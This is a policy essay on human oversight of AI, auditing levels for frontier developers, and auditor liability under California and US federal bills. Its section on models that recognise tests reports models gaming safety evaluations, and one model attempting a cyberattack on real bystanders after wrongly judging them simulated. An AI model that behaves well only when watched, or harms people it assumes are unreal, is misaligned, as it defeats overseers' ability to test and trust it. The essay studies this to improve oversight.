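*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Act lists hiring software and systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, overrule an output and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where this check is disproportionate under the law.

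These rules are based on the assumption that a person with the right tools will catch the system's mistakes, but the evidence is discouraging. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were also affected. Researchers call this tendency to over-rely on a machine's output automation bias. Police in Durham, England, used software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over what to do with the suspects, but they frequently followed the software.

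Rare errors make supervision harder still. If the triage assistant makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 adult cases and a nurse reviews 40 recommendations a shift, she will see such an error once every 25 shifts on average. The rest of the time, agreeing with the software is quick and safe. She also can't rely on the software to flag the cases that need her judgment. The EDPS cites Babylon Health's symptom checker, which National Health Service patients in Britain used and which sometimes failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.

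The AI Act mentions automation bias by name, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what this means in law. The Act requires developers to enable awareness of the bias, but awareness helps little if a nurse has 30 seconds per patient. Some overseers also lack authority. In 2020 Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

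### Meaningful human control and the moral crumple zone

A person can take part in every decision and still have very little control. In debates about autonomous weapons, campaigners asked for "meaningful human control" partly to rule out cases where a soldier just presses a button whenever a light comes on. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the phrase by adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people control an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. Their definition has two conditions, and neither requires anyone to approve each action.

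Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. For example, doctors want the sickest patients seen first, and the triage assistant may track that reason well in adults but badly in children. Having a nurse sign off on every recommendation does not correct the assistant's poor tracking in children.

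Under the tracing condition, the system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. The hospital's medical director would meet the condition only if she knew that the developer had tested the assistant on adults alone and accepted that she had to answer for its use on the children's ward.

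Auditors can check tracking by changing a fact that should matter, such as a patient's age, and seeing whether the recommendation changes sensibly. They can check tracing by interviewing the person the hospital has put in charge to find out what she understands. But tracking doesn't settle which reasons the software ought to follow when people's reasons conflict. A manager may want shorter queues while a doctor wants no missed heart attacks, and an auditor needs some further standard to decide between them.

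A person who oversees a system but has little control over it may still be blamed for its failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had taken an indicator in the control room to mean that the valve was shut. The indicator was misleading, because it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

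Operators are sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving test car owned by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver had a duty to watch the road, but it seems wrong that she alone faced criminal charges. An auditor could look for such arrangements in advance by comparing what an organisation would blame its overseers for with the time, information and authority it gives them.

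### Green's case for institutional oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency will more readily adopt a poor algorithm if a person is supposed to catch its mistakes.

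Green would move the main burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

A hospital could collect this kind of evidence fairly cheaply. Suppose it gives its nurses a training exercise that includes 100 invented cases in which the assistant's advice is dangerously wrong, and the nurses catch 40 of the errors. If the assistant makes ten dangerous errors a year in real use, the hospital should expect the nurses to miss about six. The real number may well be higher, since people are probably more alert in an exercise than late in a night shift.

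*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a form of institutional oversight for American courts called "deference to audit". US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, including 445 that they class as high-impact, and judges cannot retrace the reasoning behind every decision. Judges would instead verify that an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit could support thousands of decisions. This would save courts work but make them depend heavily on the quality of the audit, and good average performance does not help someone whose unusual case was decided wrongly.

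Institutions can also approve things without checking them, as the triage regulator did when it filed the audit report unread. The nurse should keep the power to overrule the software because she can see that a patient in the waiting room has turned grey, which a hospital board cannot. The board should find out how often she will manage to overrule the software before it decides whether to use it at all.

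### Four levels of assurance

For frontier developers, institutional oversight depends largely on how much outsiders can see. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, favorable or not, so an audit at a high AAL could find with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

**AAL-1 (limited assurance)** covers one system and usually takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor sends questions and tasks to several versions of the model, can switch off some of its safety filters, and reads a small amount of internal material. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. But the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, and learns little about the rest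 of the company.

**AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** takes months at least. The auditor has "grey-box" access, a partial view of the model's internal workings, along with samples of training records, accounts of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. The conclusions rest mainly on evidence the auditor gathered, so the auditor can detect negligence or cherry-picked results, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

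An **AAL-3 (high assurance)** audit lasts several years. The auditors have full access to the models' internals ("white-box" access) and may examine any system or decision. They monitor training and releases continuously, and someone other than the audited company pays them. They should catch most concealment, although a company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

**AAL-4 (very high assurance)** is meant to be reliable even when a company with large resources is trying hard to cheat. The audit has no end date. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections and test the computing hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms-control treaty, and think the United States and China might need something like it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

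Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They very roughly estimate that it costs $300,000 to $600,000. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as companies that within the past year had a system no more than three months behind the best, is AAL-2, which would cost $1 million or more. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and estimated that each would cost several million dollars a year.

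These recommendations depend on what auditors can do as well as on what the risk calls for. If a developer's mistakes could be irreversible, the principle of proportion arguably already calls for AAL-3. An AAL-2 audit would then leave a known risk of undetected deception, which somebody has to accept or reduce by other means, such as restricting the developer's internal use of its most capable models.

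METR's work at the developer Anthropic in autumn 2026 gives some idea of what deeper access adds to an audit. METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release by sending it tasks and using some information from the company, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. This is close to AAL-1 as Brundage and colleagues describe it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this study, METR saw internal performance data, staffing figures and records of computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees, which is nearer to AAL-2. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, although the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests.

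With this fuller access, METR could challenge Anthropic's judgement on a specific point. METR read a private version of the report Anthropic had published on the risks of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outsider who could only send tasks to the models would have had little basis for that finding.

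### Access to confidential material

Deeper access creates risks for the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the defence think tank RUSI, lists seven, including theft of the model, accidental exposure of secrets, and access that continues after the work has ended. It rates how serious each risk is for six kinds of access, so that a developer can match its precautions to what the auditor needs. Its safeguards follow familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access their task requires and ending it on a set date. Readers might expect the study to take developers' worries seriously, since Google supported the project and developers took part in its workshops, but the worries are reasonable. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier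 developers.

Before a merger, companies often let a small team inspect a rival's confidential records in a closed "clean room", and keep that team away from decisions in which the knowledge would give them an advantage. An AI auditor could likewise work on the developer's premises or on a laptop that the developer monitors. The auditor's tests also need protection, because a developer that can watch them can prepare its next model for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, have tried software that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

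Auditors with secure access to evidence may not be allowed to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they must trust METR's interpretation of it.

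Developers can also use security as an excuse to withhold evidence. A developer that refuses an auditor's request should have to name the risk and offer another way to see the evidence, such as letting the auditor read a document on site without copying it. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle such disputes quickly, so that a developer cannot win by stalling.

### What a clean result supports

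An auditor with complete access can still run only so many tests. The triage auditor found no dangerous errors in 2,000 adult cases, but a rare error could easily have escaped. If the assistant makes a dangerous error once in every 5,000 adult cases, the chance that 2,000 random cases contain none is

(1 − 1/5000)^2000 ≈ 0.67.

About two audits in three would miss the error. The auditor would need about 15,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Whether that is worth the expense depends on how many people the assistant will assess. A hospital with 10,000 adult cases a year should expect about two such errors annually, and a hundred such hospitals should expect about 200.

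The result provides no evidence about children, and a useful test on them needs a separate sample. Including a few children among the 2,000 patients wouldn't have helped much. If 100 of the patients had been children and the assistant had made no dangerous errors with them, the auditor could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the rate of dangerous errors in children was below about 3%.

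Auditors can find faults faster by choosing cases where they expect trouble, such as babies with a high fever, but the result then no longer gives the error rate in ordinary use. For frontier models, random sampling is impractical as the main method. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every million tasks. An auditor would need about three million random tests without a failure to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, and a model that handled ten million tasks a day would do it about ten times a day. People who want to misuse a model also look for weak points that random tests may miss. Auditors therefore have a strong reason to examine how the developer monitors its models and responds when something goes wrong, as well as to test the models themselves.

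### Models that recognise tests

These calculations also assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. For frontier models, that assumption is becoming less safe. UK AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

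The problem affects both American and Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

In the worst case, a model's ability to recognise tests could make a clean result almost uninformative. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and runs a test that would reveal the tendency 90% of the time. A clean result should lower the auditor's estimate to about 1%. Now suppose that a model with the tendency would recognise 95% of such tests and behave well in all of them. The test would then reveal the tendency only 4.5% of the time, and a clean result would lower the estimate from 10% to 9.6%.

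Real models may be far from this worst case, because a model can suspect a test without acting any differently. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect by examining its models' internal states during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's method connected Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a fair complaint, since an auditor needs to know the size of the effect to decide how far to discount a clean result.

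A model may also behave worse when it believes its situation is simulated. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, the model Mythos 5 tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation. An auditor should therefore be more reluctant to dismiss a bad result than a good one.

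Experts disagree about how much can be learned from staged tests. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 study based partly on 25 expert interviews, found that existing oversight methods largely worked but that their foundations were likely to erode. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that one limitation of its safety case is that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

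Because a model may act differently when it suspects a test, auditors can rely less on tests of the finished model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where its staff use a model. Auditors can check these procedures through records and interviews, without relying on the model's behaviour.

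### A hiring tool and a frontier model

The principle of proportion leads to very different audits for a tool that ranks job applicants and for a frontier model:

| | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Employers unfairly turn down many good applicants | Major cyberattacks, or AI agents that people cannot stop |
| Reversibility | Partial: an employer can reconsider or compensate applicants, if anyone notices | Possibly none |
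| What others can check | Researchers can submit matched applications, but an applicant sees only a rejection | The public can test released models, but not internal ones or the company's safeguards |
| Human oversight | A recruiter who reads some of the rejected applications and can reverse the result | Automated monitors, with staff who investigate alerts and can shut the model down |
| Audit | A few weeks, repeated regularly, using the employer's own records | AAL-2 at least, covering the whole company, with further checks after major changes |

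For the hiring tool, 2,000 cases can be enough. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 men and 1,000 women at random from past applicants and finds that the tool passed 30% of the men and 24% of the women. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 400 such samples. The gap does not prove discrimination, because the two groups might differ in experience, so the auditor should then compare applicants with similar records. The outcome being measured is common, and the auditor can measure it without seeing inside the model.

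Statutes tend to use computing power or revenue to decide which developers need the most scrutiny. Both are easy to measure but only loosely related to the harm a product can do. An audit of a frontier model's developer, for example, would not show whether a hiring tool built on that model treats women fairly. The right amount of scrutiny can also change while the software stays the same. If one employer uses the hiring tool, an applicant it unfairly rejects can apply elsewhere, but if most employers in a city use it, the same fault could shut her out of nearly every job she applies for. A brief audit from the tool's early days would then no longer be enough.

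## Who oversees the auditors, and when they should be liable

An auditor may keep doing brief audits of a hiring tool long after most employers in a city have adopted it, or may do a longer audit badly, so somebody has to notice these failures. But the argument for outside auditors was that developers have an interest in the result and the people affected can't check the work themselves. Both points also apply to auditors, so if they are reasons to audit a developer, they are also reasons to audit its auditor, then whoever audits the auditor, in an endless series that philosophers call a regress.

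### Where the chain can stop

The regress is less serious in practice than in principle, because each new level of oversight has less left to find. Suppose auditors write seriously misleading reports in 10 of every 100 audits, and an overseer who reviews them all catches half, leaving five. A second overseer who catches half of those leaves 2.5, and a third leaves 1.25. If each overseer costs about the same, adding another will eventually cost more than it saves. However, this assumes that overseers make their mistakes independently. If all three think that an audit of the triage assistant need only cover adults, none of them will object that it left out children. Adding an overseer with different interests and expertise is therefore usually better than adding another of the same kind.

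Until 2002, the large accounting firms in the United States reviewed each other's quality controls. Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a clean review about a month after Andersen's client Enron filed for bankruptcy. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects a selection of each firm's audits, and can fine firms or bar individuals from the work. Listed companies must pay a fee to fund the PCAOB, so an unhappy audit client can't withdraw its money.

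The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, in turn oversees the PCAOB, appointing its members and approving its budget and rules. Congress oversees the SEC, and voters elect Congress. Because this chain ends with the public, for whose benefit the audits exist, a public body has a better claim than a private one to be the last overseer. However, few voters could tell a careful inspection from a careless one. Public overseers can also fail. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, partly because some of its staff had used leaked lists of planned PCAOB inspections to improve their audit files in advance.

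Overseers can also check each other without anyone at the top. A regulator can re-examine some of an auditor's work, journalists and courts can examine the regulator, and a developer can challenge an auditor's mistake. This works best when the parties have different interests. Deloitte and Andersen were in the same business and relied on the same system of friendly reviews, so neither had much reason to criticize the other.

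The philosopher Onora O'Neill offered another answer in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*. She argued that targets and detailed reporting rules often damage professional work because people start trying to meet the targets instead of helping the patient or pupil. She proposed "intelligent accountability", under which professionals keep some room for judgment but must explain their work to people with the time and experience to assess it. On this view, there doesn't need to be a final overseer, as long as somebody competent can ask the triage auditor why it accepted an adults-only assignment and judge its reasons.

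O'Neill's proposal suits AI audits because so much of an audit consists of judgments that no checklist can settle. But it needs informed questioners, and few people both understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that build them. It also does little about an auditor who lies. A public body with the power to open an auditor's files could fill these gaps if its inspectors asked the kind of questions O'Neill proposes instead of checking for signatures.

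### Audits that comfort without informing

More oversight can also make things worse. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power studied how auditing had spread through British hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors often couldn't judge the work itself, so they checked the organisation's own systems for checking it. Organisations then produced what auditors could inspect, such as policies, committees and records, while the work itself might hardly change. Power called the results "rituals of verification", which reassure people without giving them much information. He also noticed that when an audit fails, people tend to demand more auditing and seldom ask whether auditing was the right tool.

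A change to SB 813, one of California's new laws on AI auditors, shows how easily this can happen. A late draft defined the audits it covered as checks of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Legislators then changed the definition to checks of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). An auditor could therefore approve a developer's procedure for setting age limits without finding out whether the triage assistant works for a child.

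Checking controls has some value, especially when models can recognise tests, but the danger is that nobody checks anything else. An overseer could watch for ritual auditing by counting how often an auditor's work leads a client to change, delay or withdraw a product. Suppose one system in ten has a serious fault and a competent auditor finds 60% of such faults. Each audit then has a 6% chance of finding one, and the chance that 50 audits in a row find nothing is 0.94^50, or about 5%. An auditor with 50 clean reports might have unusually careful clients, but its overseer should read some of the audit files.

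### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 controls who may sell certain AI audits, and SB 813 lets the state recognise some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. They may accept reasonable fees from the companies they audit, but they must not audit their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also must not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the company in the subject being audited.

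The rules on auditors moving to the companies they audit are weaker. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier version would also have stopped them taking one for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule. An auditor could now give a company a favourable audit and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the state's attorney general. But the law doesn't require the agency to inspect audits routinely, so the agency depends heavily on complaints. The audited company receives the report and has little reason to complain that it was too lenient. The parents of the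 child in the triage case would have reason to complain, but the law gives them no right to see the report.

The California Board of Accountancy oversees licensed accountants. If the agency finds that one has broken the law, it notifies the board, which investigates and reports back. The board has long experience investigating professional misconduct, though its staff may know little about machine learning. Accountants who follow their profession's standards also count as meeting the law's independence rules.

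Cost could also be a problem. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If those costs were $5 million a year and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a big accounting firm could afford more easily than a small group of specialists.

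SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer that does hire one may pay it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. By 1 January 2028 the agency must write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Those procedures must take account of false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. To help write the rules, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers may be quick to notice a rule that favours a rival.

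Together the laws give California powers like the PCAOB's to register and discipline auditors, but they don't provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's. California could ask its agency to recheck a random sample of AI audits, much like the backchecks in Gujarat. Until it does, the state will learn about bad audits mostly when somebody complains or gets hurt.

### What a certificate is worth in court

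SB 813, sponsored by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, originally offered developers much more. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have made certification by a state-designated private body a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable. The certifier might lose its designation, but that would not compensate the family. The analysis also questions whether the attorney general could "continuously monitor the monitors", and notes that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself.

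The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the shield. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the May 2025 version only created a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could rebut it with evidence. The amendments of 5 January 2026 removed the presumption. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists no shield among the amended version's provisions, although its note on costs still mentions the old presumption. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) proposed the wording that became law, under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

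If the triage assistant had passed the relevant check, the child's parents would have been in a very different position under each version:

| Version | Effect in a lawsuit | What the parents would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence | Intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified system's developer took reasonable care | Evidence that it did not, as well as the rest of their case |
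| January 2026 | None stated | Negligence in the usual way |
| Final law | An audit to a standard identified under the law is evidence, but doesn't decide the case | Negligence in the usual way |

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay about conflicts of interest in such schemes, describes SB 813 as a failed bill, but it has since become law without its liability shield.

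The final wording seems fair. A court can give a developer credit for a good audit, while the parents can use the same report to show that the developer knew about the adults-only limit. It is less clear which standards will count. The July version would have set up a commission to write safety standards, but the final law only requires the agency to identify and consider existing ones while it draws up its criteria for IVOs.

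Connecticut is trying a similar compromise. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs for a multi-year pilot programme that Fathom helped to promote. AI Frontiers reports that certification will help a company in court without entirely shielding it. According to BABL AI, the pilot's first version let a company use its verification as evidence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not in enforcement cases brought by the state. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes the provisions that later replaced this version as substantially similar.

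There is good reason to treat state enforcement cases and private lawsuits differently. If a certificate counted against the state in enforcement cases, the state could find it harder to correct an IVO's mistake. In private lawsuits, a company will show the court a favourable certificate but is unlikely to volunteer that another IVO refused to certify the same product. Courts would get a more balanced picture if IVOs had to report refusals to the state and injured people could find out about them.

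### When an auditor should pay

A certificate affects the developer's liability, but the auditor may be liable too. US courts have long worried about how far auditors' liability should extend. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for negligence alone when the lender suing them had relied on their audit but had not hired them. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

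Courts can be more generous to plaintiffs who suffer a physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. An AI auditor that carelessly certified a medical product might face a similar claim. The triage auditor could answer that its certification did not cover children, and the case might depend on how prominently it had disclosed that limit.

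The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the theory behind such claims in a 1986 paper on gatekeepers, people who can prevent someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate with it. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts is a gatekeeper. Gatekeeper liability penalizes gatekeepers who cooperate when they should have refused. Kraakman argued that it makes sense only if penalties on the wrongdoer aren't enough, gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to refuse, they can reliably prevent the wrong, and the law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

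Auditors of frontier models probably meet the first two conditions. A developer that causes a large enough catastrophe will go bankrupt before it has paid for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit can't fully deter it. An auditor that depends on the developer for work also has a reason to stay quiet.

Whether the third condition is met depends on the law. Under SB 813, a developer that dislikes one IVO's opinion can hire another or go without one, so making the first IVO liable wouldn't keep a dangerous product off the market. Gatekeeper liability is more useful where a developer needs an auditor's approval to go ahead. The fourth condition is the hardest for AI auditors to meet, since even a careful auditor can miss a rare fault or fail to notice that a model has detected that it was being tested. If courts hold auditors liable for faults that nobody could have found at a reasonable cost,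 auditors will charge more or refuse the work without finding many more faults.

The temptation to stay quiet is easier to put into numbers. Suppose an auditor discovers a serious problem and expects to lose *F* in future fees if it reports it. If it hides the problem, there is a probability *p* that someone will expose it, and it will then lose *L* in damages, fines and lost business. Ignoring the auditor's conscience, honesty pays only if

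*p* × *L* ≥ *F*, or *L* ≥ *F* / *p*.

If an auditor has $5 million in future fees at stake and a 10% chance of exposure, it must face a loss of at least $50 million to be deterred. If the chance of exposure is only 2%, the loss must be at least $250 million, which could be more than the whole firm is worth. If the chance is 50%, $10 million is enough. A regulator that repeats some of an auditor's tests makes exposure more likely, so it can deter as well as a much larger penalty would, and unlike a lawsuit, it doesn't have to wait until somebody is hurt.

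Many auditors are honest for better reasons than this calculation, but it still matters because a developer that can choose its auditor may look for a dishonest one.

### Immunity for licensed auditors

Section 5(q) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would make the largest frontier developers hire licensed IVOs, goes in nearly the opposite direction. As introduced in July 2026, it would make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed. (Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the revision may treat IVOs differently.)

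The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in public-health emergencies. That definition requires more than recklessness. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known it had no justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

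Injured people would also have to prove misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. But evidence that an IVO deliberately ignored a danger would probably be in those documents, so many claims could fail before the injured people could see it. A court could not find willful misconduct if the IVO had followed its legal duties and the government's guidelines.

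The exception doesn't cover property damage. If an IVO deliberately hid a weakness and a cyberattack then caused $2 billion in damage without seriously injuring anyone, the property's owners would have no claim against it. The bill's definition of catastrophe covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Oddly, an IVO might be liable under ordinary state law for carelessness that contributed to 40 serious injuries, but immune if there were 60.

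There is a serious case for giving auditors immunity. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and most of them are small. Suppose an IVO charges $1 million for an audit and, even if it works carefully, faces a 0.1% chance that a court will make it pay for a $1 billion disaster. Its expected liability is $1 million, equal to its fee. The IVO would have to charge at least twice as much, and such a judgment would still bankrupt it. Auditors who fear lawsuits may also accept only narrow assignments, fill their reports with disclaimers or avoid putting doubts in writing. If immunity persuades a competent auditor to do work that nobody would otherwise do, the public may well be safer.

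The clause also leaves the developer's liability unchanged, so injured people could still sue the company that built the model. This makes it much less drastic than the original version of SB 813.

On the other hand, auditors who face no consequences for poor work are hardly accountable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's objections to a liability shield for developers also apply to auditors. Immunity removes a reason to take care and leaves injured people with losses they weren't responsible for. They may recover little by suing the developer after a catastrophe, because that is when the developer is most likely to run out of money. And if the developer can use the IVO's approval in its own defence, immunity for the IVO would widen the responsibility gap.

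Even the technology industry has asked for auditors to face legal consequences. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed AB 1405 in a letter that called for a framework with legal and reputational consequences for auditors' misconduct and negligence. The groups had their own reasons, since a careless auditor could condemn a company's product or leak its secrets. But it would be strange to protect an auditor's clients from its negligence without also protecting the people who might die because of it.

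The argument for immunity is strongest for auditors who did careful work and were unlucky. The July bill protects them, but it also protects reckless auditors, for whom the argument is much weaker. An auditor is reckless if, for example, it signs a report without opening the test results.

### Caps, insurance and loss of licence

A cap on damages would remove most of auditors' fear of bankruptcy while still giving them some reason to be careful. Germany caps damages for financial auditors. After the collapse of the payments company Wirecard, it raised the limit on what an auditor of a listed company can owe for ordinary negligence to €16 million, with no limit for gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing.

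In the example above, a $50 million cap would reduce a careful IVO's expected cost per audit from $1 million to $50,000 (0.1% of $50 million), or 5% of the fee. At a 10% chance of exposure, a $50 million loss would also be just enough to offset $5 million in future fees. A lower cap might not be enough, even with an exception for deliberate lies, because lies are hard to prove and courts might treat many of them as carelessness.

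A small auditor doesn't have $50 million, so a cap of that size would have to come with compulsory insurance. An insurer would want to examine the auditor's methods before setting a price, which would add an overseer with its own money at stake. But auditors who know that someone else will pay may be less careful, so the policy should make them pay part of each loss. Insurers also have little data on past AI audits. They usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so insurance is better at compensating victims of honest mistakes than at deterring an auditor from lying.

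The government can revoke an auditor's licence without a victim, a lawsuit or a rich defendant. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, it would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risks acceptably. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make the repair. This is a good rule because it gives IVOs a reason to report the problems they find and recommend repairs.

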